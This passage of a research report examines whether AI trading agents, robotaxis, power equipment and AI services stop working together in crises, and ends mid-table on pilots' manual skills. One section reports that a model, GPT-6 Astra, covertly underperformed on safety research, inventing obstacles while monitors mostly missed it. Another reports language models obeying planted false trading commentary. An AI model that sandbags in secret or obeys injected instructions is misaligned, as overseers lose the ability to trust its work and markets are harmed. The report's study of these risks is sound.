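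Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Two further tests support the explanation. The learners were much more willing to stay when a default cost investors less but the average payoff was the same. They took longer to turn against staying when each new payoff counted for less in the estimate. At *θ* = 0.8, learners at every speed first found that staying was best, but the faster ones later stopped staying.

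A market maker's income is similar, with small gains on most days and a rare large loss. A firm that trained a quoting program this way might get one that leaves the market while staying is still profitable on average. If so, a contract that repaid part of a crash loss would do more to keep the program in the market than a flat fee of the same average value. The experiment did not test this, and a firm could avoid the problem by training the program on simulated crashes, where exploring costs little money.

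Aldridge found another way that learning can lead agents to act alike. In the type of cryptocurrency market Aldridge models, traders who pay fees always lose by betting against a herd. Each trader who joins the herd makes joining more profitable for the rest, so agents that learn end up either all joining or all staying out.

### Language models that disagree

Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-0528 for the language-model investors and asked it separately for each investor's decision. These investors all left when *θ* was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.76. The risk of default made almost no difference, because the model made each decision afresh and had no losses of its own to learn from.

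Between those values, some agents left and others stayed, although they all had the same prompt. In their written reasoning, some expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all, some expected everyone to play safe, and others assumed that each investor was equally likely to do either. Anand and colleagues argue that economic theory gives no single answer in this range, so the model had no basis for choosing among these beliefs.

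Such disagreement makes it hard to predict how many investors will leave, but it also prevents them all from leaving. The disagreement disappeared when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ*. Each then reasoned that the others would leave below some cut-off, and used its own reading to decide whether to leave. More investors also stayed when the prompt did not mention funds or investing.

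Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, compared language models with people. They repeated a laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset of unknown value. Each participant received a private clue about the value, could see what earlier participants had done, and decided whether to trade. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

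The models based 61% to 97% of their decisions on their own clue, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In 0% to 9% of decisions, the models set the clue aside because of what others had done, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

That independence was partly a mistake, because earlier trades reveal other people's clues and following those trades can be profitable. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models did follow others when it was profitable, though still not readily. The professionals had received no such guidance, so these results can't be fairly compared with theirs. This version may be closer to real use, though, since a trading firm would probably give its agents similar instructions.

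The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. The original clues had neutral colours. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions.

### Similarity without imitation

Agents that never copy one another can still act alike if they read the same news and reason about it the same way. Hansen and Lee's experiment could not detect this, because each participant had a private clue. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for it by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the asset's price and its true value.

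For each model, the researchers estimated how strongly it traded to close the gap between price and value. They then measured whether the rest of its behaviour, which the gap did not explain, resembled that of the other models. If one agent's unexplained behaviour has variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two agents is *ρ*, then the average across *N* agents has variance

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

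The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not, so it sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Ten independent agents would reduce the variance to 0.0021, but ten agents with this correlation would reduce it only to about 0.011. Even with a million agents, the typical size of the group's shared departure would be about 70% of a single agent's.

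More capable models behaved more alike. Ross and colleagues rated capability by a public ranking and a general knowledge test, neither of which measures trading skill. These ratings, and whether two models came from the same company, together accounted for about half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference by itself, so a regulator might achieve little by telling firms to use different suppliers.

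The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The unexplained behaviour is also not necessarily an error, since a sensible trader might react to a price trend or an analyst's opinion. Capable models may behave alike because they all react sensibly to these signals, so the floor is dangerous only when the shared reaction is wrong.

Ross and colleagues showed both outcomes in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders were either language models, which received an estimate of the true value, or programs that traded at random. Separate runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini 2.0 Flash model. As each model replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely.

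The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary in every round, claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. When the true value was 120, an agent that believed this would have estimated the value at about 92 to 96. If the price was still near 100, the agent would have sold when it should have bought.

When language models were the only traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Under mixed, harmless commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards its true value. Under the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of those from Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

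This fits the opening section's definition of reversal, because the agents kept trading but did the opposite of what the market needed. However, the commentary all agreed and included an instruction, so the experiment partly tested whether the agents would obey it. Real news is rarely so consistent, and a real trader can look for another source.

### Halting agents that sell

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied what happens when AI agents trade during a crash that someone else started. They first recorded how three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) managed a holding of 300 shares after price changes of different sizes. They then filled a simulated market with agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as those models.

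DeepSeek's model usually sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold, and Luna never traded on price changes alone. The market also contained value traders, who followed a fixed rule and bought whenever the price was below the share's true value of $100. A large seller, modelled on the one in 2010, then sold 220,000 shares in five minutes.

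| Simulated market | Deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 10.8% |
| 400 agents, an even mix of the three models | 12.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents that decide every minute, not every four | 35.9% |
| No AI agents, and half the usual buying by value traders | 18.4% |

Together, the 400 DeepSeek agents held 120,000 shares, just over half as many as the large seller sold, but they nearly doubled the fall in price. The fall was worse when the agents decided faster, because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. Part of the extra fall came from a rule that made each sale move the price further in volatile periods. Without that rule, the DeepSeek agents deepened the fall only to 13.4%.

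The three models reacted very differently to falling prices, which seems to conflict with the similarity Ross and colleagues found. But all three usually sold their whole holding after a single false headline, and with 400 agents running any of these models, the headline caused a crash in every run. How alike the models are therefore depends on the trigger. As with the ten market makers in the earlier example, an average correlation can hide a rare event that moves every agent at once.

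Wang and Saxena then added two controls that work outside the language model. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The other barred an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Either control alone brought the 17.3% fall back to 9.2%, while a trading pause like the one on American exchanges reduced it only to 12.9%. After the false headline, the automatic freeze kept the fall to about 1%.

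The limit has to stop the agent without selling its shares. Conventional stop-loss orders, which sell once the loss reaches a set size, caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits, much like the loss spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe.

Both successful controls are safe stops, and they work because these agents are investors, so halting one during a crash removes a seller from the market. Using the same control on a market maker would remove a buyer and could deepen the fall. In the simulation, halving the value traders' buying, with no AI involved, did slightly more damage than adding 400 DeepSeek agents.

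False alarms would also do more harm with market makers than with investors. In an hour without any shock, the freeze took effect about 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and about 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. An investor loses little by waiting ten minutes on a calm day, but if every market maker followed the same freezing rule, each false alarm would leave the market without new quotes for that long.

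### The market maker is usually a formula

In most of these experiments, AI agents choose whether to buy or sell, but how easily they can trade is set by a fixed rule. The market maker in Ross and colleagues' simulation always quotes a spread of 0.5%, however fast the price is falling. Wang and Saxena's simulation has no separate market maker, only value traders and a formula for how far each sale moves the price. These simulations can show how much selling AI agents would add in a crisis, but not whether an AI market maker would stay in the market.

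Simulations in which the market maker does withdraw usually write the withdrawal into its rules. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrashGym*, calculate how much it offers at each price as

normal amount × max(0.25, 1 − *βS*/*κ*),

where *S* measures how far and how fast the price has fallen, *κ* sets the scale of that measure and *β* sets how strongly the market maker reacts. With *β* = 0.5, a normal amount of 40 and *κ* = 40, the market maker offers 20 when *S* reaches 40, and 10 when *S* is 60 or more. It never leaves completely, and its profits play no part in the decision.

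In *CrashGym*, a language model plays a policymaker preparing for a crash. It can force heavily indebted investors to sell some of their holdings in advance, or place a standing order to buy as a backstop. Across 24 simulated markets, letting the model first experiment on a copy of the market cut its average shortfall from the best choice by 57%. AI might therefore help a backstop provider decide when to act, although the size of the gain is very uncertain.

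Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, data from past Bitcoin crashes and asked it for typical settings for four kinds of trader. For market makers, one setting was the level of volatility at which they cancel their quotes. The simulation then ran without the model.

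With Mistral's settings, 17.6% of runs ended in a crash, compared with 0.8% when the settings were spread evenly over a wide range. The exit level may not explain this difference, because the settings for other traders changed too. The researchers also built in the assumption that volatility would drive market makers out. In the Canadian and Indian records described earlier, market makers instead took a larger part in trading when volatility was high.

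Some researchers have trained market-making programs without using language models. *Robust Market Making* (2025) let such a program choose when to quote, as long as it quoted for a minimum share of the time, and found that pausing helped it control its holdings while still making a profit. This requirement resembles the Paris contract, which allowed a firm to be absent for about 25 minutes a day. A program that maximises profit under such a contract has a strong incentive to be absent during the worst minutes.

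In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), training a program to allow for uncertainty had a milder effect. When the simulation disrupted how its orders were filled, the program quoted prices about 10% further from the middle than a simpler program did, which would add a fifth of a cent to a two-cent spread. When buyers outnumbered sellers, it moved its prices closer to the middle.

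Both studies examined one program's strategy, so neither shows whether several programs would leave the market together. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that market makers learning from the same flow of orders can steady prices in calm periods and then withdraw together when their holdings become hard to manage.

### Language models as market makers

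In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), GPT-4o played all eight traders in a simulated share market, including two market makers. Lopez-Lira prompted the market makers to earn the spread, place buy orders slightly below the current price and sell orders slightly above it, and keep the spread proportional to volatility.

Lopez-Lira found that the agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. A market maker that maximises profit would leave at that point, but such an agent might stay in a crisis if its prompt told it to.

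The experiment did not test this. Lopez-Lira designed a "market stress" scenario, with optimistic and pessimistic traders of unequal wealth, but reported results only for two other scenarios. In one, the price started at half the share's value of $28 and rose towards it. In the other, the price started at double that value and stayed well above it. The market makers also had 20 times the cash and shares of the other traders, so they were unlikely to run out of money as the specialists did in 1987.

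The agents' instructions would have weakened the market in a crash. An agent that follows a prompt to widen its spread in proportion to volatility will quote prices far from the last trade just when somebody urgently needs to sell, which gives the seller little help. A prompt meant for crises would need the same details as the binding contract outlined in the previous section.

Even if an agent obeys an instruction to stay in the market, a firm that is losing money can rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off, so the exchange still needs a contract with the firm. The agents in Ross and colleagues' market also acted on false commentary that contained trading instructions, so an obedient market maker might leave if it received a message telling it to.

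None of these studies used the strongest language models of late 2026. GPT-4o and most of Hansen and Lee's models date from 2024, and the DeepSeek model in the fund experiment dates from May 2025. Wang and Saxena's models are the most recent, but two of the three are "Flash" versions, which give up some ability for speed and low cost. OpenAI and Google have since released a newer generation. If the trend Ross and colleagues found continues, newer models will behave even more alike, but their study cannot show whether the shared behaviour will be better.

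To study the untested question of whether language models stop supplying liquidity in a crash, an experiment would make them the main suppliers, give them limited money, and put them through the same crash with and without a duty to quote. It would need to record their quotes and completed trades separately, since a firm can post buy orders and sell at the same time. It could also compare ten copies of one model with ten different models to show whether variety keeps some of them in the market.

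In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare language models with rule-based programs and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike or less alike. It was still under way in June 2026. Because its language models manage investment portfolios, it too will mainly show how AI investors behave.

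## Robotaxis, power equipment and AI agents in critical roles

No experiment has yet shown whether AI market makers would leave a falling market together, but other automated systems have stopped together in real emergencies: robotaxis on city streets, and solar plants and data centres on power grids. Outsiders can often see why these systems stopped and who had to deal with the result.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

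On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car stays stopped as a precaution until a remote assistant, a person at a screen, confirms that it can go.

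Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a later filing to the state regulator of passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours after signals began to fail at noon. But at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m.

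Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts mistook these stops for more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count includes waits in ordinary traffic, and after over 96% of the stops the car drove on by itself. Even if every stop had been at a different dark signal, the cars would have crossed at least 5,400 dark signals without stopping that long.

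A few badly placed cars still seriously hindered emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed for the city's emergency services, describes three cases. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

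Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent most of the time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). SFMTA said Waymo had also needed a text from the mayor to act during an emergency the previous June.

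Robotaxis remained on the streets after rides were suspended, and reports to the city about them peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. A stopped car still occupies its lane, whereas a market maker that cancels its quotes leaves nothing to obstruct other traders. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Someone may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each car separately.

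Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more, a spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). But the city's records show at least four such incidents involving emergency workers. These workers were already busy because the blackout had raised emergency calls by about 40%. At a city hearing in March, both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency.

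### A queue of identical questions

A fallback that works every day can fail within minutes. For example, suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and an assistant needs one minute to answer each request. On an ordinary day each car sends two requests an hour, which creates 2,000 minutes of work each hour and keeps about 33 assistants busy. If a blackout raises the rate to 20 requests an hour per car, the company needs about 333.

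Suppose a robotaxi company has 1,000 cars and 50 remote assistants, 50% more than it needs on an ordinary day. In a crisis, each car needs a minute of help after every two minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 50 requests a minute, so each car gets help only once every 20 minutes and spends 17 of those minutes waiting in the road. At any moment about 850 cars are waiting, although every car and assistant is working as intended.

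Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request took a minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per car per hour. At that speed, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have needed 276 assistants if each car had sent 20 requests an hour. The company's filing doesn't give the actual number of requests or how long each one took. A Waymo manager told the city hearing that the company can add assistants as demand rises, but its representatives would not say when it would have more capacity.

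Hiring enough people for the worst hour is expensive. One version of a California bill, SB 1246, set a minimum of one remote assistant for every five cars, according to the California Legislature's analysis. In the analysis's example, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need 200 assistants. They could handle 12 requests per car per hour, but on an ordinary day they would be idle five sixths of the time. The legislature has since passed the bill and sent it to the governor, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, published by the senator's office.

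Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send requests about the same loss of power to a district's signals. The company can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars need fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests also sets off an alert. In the example, 50 assistants could keep up if each car sent only three requests an hour. However, cars cross more dark intersections without a human check, and a mistake in the regional marking would affect every car in the region.

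### New rules, and the storms of November 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, used to learn of stalled cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report each "immobilization" and whether several of their cars stopped at once.

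The definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve, or to drive in person or remotely. It excludes a car that blocks a lane for half an hour until an assistant confirms that it can go, and then drives itself away. Under this definition, more than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco would have gone unreported to the DMV, though the passenger-service regulator collects its own figures on stops.

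According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area or operation in bad weather, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. However, a San Francisco fire official said that remote staff sometimes could not move a car, so a prompt answer does not guarantee that anyone can move it.

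San Francisco also asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans, test them with local agencies and expand them as their fleets grow. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, asked Waymo about its procedures for disruptions but ruled that the agency's objection was outside the scope of their review. They approved the company's updated safety plan in August, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

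Three months later, a storm caused similar trouble. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The following week, the company and the mayor announced a pause across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The second pause gave riders notice and kept empty cars out of the way of emergency crews. But it still took the whole Bay Area fleet out of service at once, and anyone who had planned to travel by Waymo in the storm had to find a bus or a human driver.

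### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In the Chinese city of Wuhan, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road and could not move, whereas most of the cars in San Francisco could still drive once they had an answer. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters (2026) reported.

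Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

Traffic and transport officials went out with Apollo Go staff to deal with the cars. This fallback is slow because somebody has to travel to each car. If ten crews each needed 12 minutes per car, they would take two hours to clear 100. Gioino reported that Beijing suspended new robotaxi activity a few weeks later.

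Under the opening section's test, a stoppage is a choice if money or a contract would have kept the agent working. The Wuhan stoppage was a technical failure, because better incentives to keep driving would have made no difference that night. Baidu already earned nothing from a stopped car and had every reason to avoid the publicity. The vehicles stopped together because they shared a dependency, and adding more Apollo Go cars would have left more of them stuck in the road.

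### Power equipment that disconnects to protect itself

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment and keep its voltage within a narrow range. When lightning or a broken part short-circuits a line, voltage drops over a wide area until automatic switches isolate the fault, usually within a tenth of a second.

Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn their direct current into alternating current. Too much current or voltage can destroy an inverter, so its software disconnects it when readings leave a set range. Similar protection in a data centre switches its computers to batteries and then to diesel generators. Each device protects its owner's equipment, but many devices with similar settings detect the same disturbance at once.

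The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, measured one such event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). On 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Automatic switches kept trying to reconnect the line, so the fault produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

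Data centres then took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid. Some of their backup systems switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. As with the market makers in Aldridge's model, returning required much more than an end to the conditions that had made them leave.

The data centres' customers may not have noticed anything, but the grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more supply than demand, and voltage and frequency rose. Operators brought the voltage back down, and the grid kept running. A larger group of data centres using the same rule would have caused a larger disturbance.

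Solar plants have also disconnected because of faulty readings. During a Californian wildfire in August 2016, short circuits on transmission lines led to the loss of about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. NERC found that many inverters had misread a momentary distortion as a dangerous drop in the grid's frequency. Trading firms similarly could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real on 6 May 2010.

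Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. In a report that October, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage.

Generating plants in southern Spain disconnected as voltage rose. Many had been absorbing reactive power, which pushes voltage up when the grid has too much of it. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further, and more plants disconnected. Spain lost over 2,000 megawatts of generation in about 20 seconds, and the whole system collapsed seconds later.

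The Spanish government's investigation, published in June 2025, found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day. Several conventional power plants were paid to help control voltage but absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Some plants also appear to have disconnected before voltage reached the level at which disconnection was allowed. The grid operator and the power companies still blame each other.

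In the first of these failures, the conventional plants were running and selling electricity but fell short on the other job the grid needed from them, so a check on which plants were connected at noon would have missed the problem. Similarly, contracted market makers in Paris met their quoting targets over the month but sold during the worst minutes.

### Rules that oblige equipment to stay connected

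Ride-through rules specify the disturbances that equipment must withstand without disconnecting, usually as a curve that gives a minimum time for each depth of voltage dip. Under a long-standing NERC standard for generators, for example, protective settings could not disconnect a plant for 0.15 seconds if voltage fell to 40% of normal, or for two seconds if it fell to 70%. After that time, they could disconnect the plant to protect it.

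A 2003 American engineering standard required small solar installations to disconnect quickly when voltage became abnormal, partly so that a rooftop panel would not keep a line live while someone repaired it. This was sensible when panels were rare. Once they supplied a large share of the power, disconnecting them could turn a short voltage dip into a power shortage, and the 2018 version of the standard required them to stay connected through many disturbances.

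The voltage dips of July 2024 were each short enough that the NERC standard would have required a generator to stay connected. But the standard covered generators, not customers such as data centres. Extending its curve to data centres would not have been enough, because their backup systems reacted to the number of dips. A rule for data centres would have to specify how many dips in a row they must withstand.

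Engineers can test a ride-through duty before a crisis by simulating the dip or applying it to a sample device. The owner pays most of the cost when buying or adjusting the equipment. A market maker's duty to stay in the market is harder to enforce because the firm can lose more money each minute it stays during a crash, and a test on a calm day can't show whether it will accept those losses.

### When a shared AI service stops, or does less

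AI agents that work over the internet depend on both the company that runs the model and the networks that carry its traffic. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network sits between users and a large share of the world's websites, failed for about three hours. Cloudflare reported that a database change had doubled the size of a file its software used to recognise automated visitors. The software crashed because the file then had more entries than its fixed limit allowed.

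The company's systems sent a new copy of the file to machines across the network every few minutes, so the fault spread everywhere. Engineers first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by putting back an earlier copy.

The services that many people could not reach included ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to competing companies. The models had not failed, but work that relied on either had to wait. A business that pays for both in case one fails can still lose access to both when a network they share goes down.

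An agent can also keep running but perform poorly, which is less obvious than an outage to the people who depend on it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

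This fits the definition of abandonment, because the model stopped doing part of its assigned job while researchers relied on the results. The trading firms did something similar when they kept their spreads narrow but cut the quantities they offered. A trader can discover that cut by placing a large order, but a researcher who receives failed work can't easily tell whether the model tried, because at these success rates most items fail either way.

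Suppose an overseer compares the two kinds of task and treats each graded item as an independent trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.06² ≈ 490

items of each kind. A team that gave the model a few dozen tasks a month would take a long time to notice, and would notice only if it had matched tasks to compare.

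OpenAI found the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, including teaching models to evade monitors. An open refusal also lets a researcher give the task to someone else. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

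The finding shows that an AI agent can reduce its effort in response to the description of a task, without an outage or an instruction from its owner. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a description that reduces one copy's effort may affect all of them. The finding comes from ordinary research tasks, so it does not show how the model would behave in an emergency.

### From markets to AI agents in four premises

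The market evidence suggests an argument about AI agents in any critical role. In a crisis, the agents will probably stop together and leave the work undone if continuing would harm whoever controls them, the rules let them stop, the same trigger reaches many of them at once, and no substitute is ready.

| Case | Did staying threaten a cost to the controller? | Did the rules allow the exit? | What did the agents share? | Was a substitute ready? |
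|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris market makers, 2013 | yes, trading losses | yes, for short periods | falls across many stocks | partly, slower traders |
| Waymo, San Francisco | yes, a possible crash | yes | dark signals and one pool of assistants | too few people to answer requests and move cars |
| Baidu, Wuhan | no sign of it | it was a fault | probably a common system | only crews sent to each car |
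| Data centres, July 2024 | yes, damaged equipment | yes | the same voltage dips | yes, the grid coped |
| Power plants, Spain | yes, damaged equipment | for some plants | rising voltage | no |
| Cloudflare | no | it was a fault | one oversized file | not for many customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | no known cost to OpenAI | not covertly | one model's training | possibly, but nobody knew to use it |

The first premise applies least well to AI agents. A quoting program's trading losses fall on the firm that owns it, so the comparison depends on what an owner loses by keeping its system running. A hospital would want to keep an AI agent that schedules beds running in an emergency, because another hour uses little computing time and losing the agent could do far more harm.

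The company that supplies the agent may have different interests from the hospital that uses it. Suppose an hour of service earns the supplier $100 but carries a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that costs it $1 million in damages. The expected loss is $1,000, so the supplier does better by switching the agent off, even if the hospital would then lose $50,000. The premise that agents stop working in a crisis can therefore hold without any trading, wherever the supplier is liable for the agent's errors but not for the losses caused by switching it off.

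Robotaxi companies face a version of this imbalance. In August 2023, after cars from Waymo's rival Cruise had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, California's DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company lost its permit and never regained it. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, so the two penalties don't show how severely the DMV treats blocking a street compared with injuring someone. But a company that compared them would have reason to make its cars stop when their software is unsure.

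The second premise depends on the rules of each field. California requires driverless car companies to explain how a car will come to a controlled stop after a system failure, so the law in effect requires a safe way to stop working. Ride-through rules forbid power equipment from disconnecting during a grid disturbance, up to a set limit. An AI supplier's obligations depend largely on its contract. If a contract refunds 10% of a $1,000 monthly fee after an outage, the supplier pays $100 whether the customer was briefly inconvenienced or lost a day's work.

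Neither of these premises is necessary for harm. Baidu and Cloudflare had nothing to gain from stopping, and OpenAI had not told its model to hold back. Market theory explains why agents that work properly may choose to leave. It explains little about stoppages caused by faults or by habits that a model acquires in training, which may turn out to be more common among AI agents.

The evidence for shared triggers is stronger. The trigger can be an outside event that many machines detect, such as a voltage dip, or a fault in a component they all use. It can also be a shortage in a shared fallback. During the blackout, cars that each needed only a minute of help stopped because there wasn't enough help for all of them. Language models also behaved similarly in simulated markets, so separately owned agents might react alike to the same message.

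A company that owns a whole fleet can update every machine in it, whereas nobody can reprogram every market maker at once. Waymo began changing its fleet's software within days of the blackout. But this control also allows a faulty update to spread quickly, as happened with Cloudflare's oversized file.

The cases differ most in whether a substitute is ready. Markets have an unusual advantage because a falling price gives others more reason to buy, and buyers did eventually return on 6 May 2010. By contrast, nobody earned more for moving a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way as the delay grew. Outside markets, someone usually has to arrange and pay for the substitute in advance.

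Private backups can make a public problem worse. In July 2024, the data centres could leave the grid with little disruption to themselves because they had their own batteries and generators. AI services could fail in a similar way if every customer has the same backup supplier. Suppose two suppliers each serve 100 customers and have room for 130. If one fails and all its customers switch to the other, 200 customers compete for 130 places, although any one of them could have switched alone without trouble.

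For many AI agents, the substitute is still the person who used to do the work. A network outage, model failure or oversized file that stops the agent won't stop that person. But they can take over only while an employer keeps them on staff, gives them access to the work, and makes sure they can still do it.

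## Whether people keep the skills to take over

Automation takes over the routine work that kept people in practice. Bainbridge (1983) described the consequences for operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable. They automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, including deciding what to do when the machine fails. The operator has to watch the machine and take over from it, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

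An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may handle it like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

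Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by operating it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do that.

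Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions in real time.

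Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper's argument is based on earlier studies, and it does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because computers have done much of their flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments. But only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. None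 practised navigating without the flight computer.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
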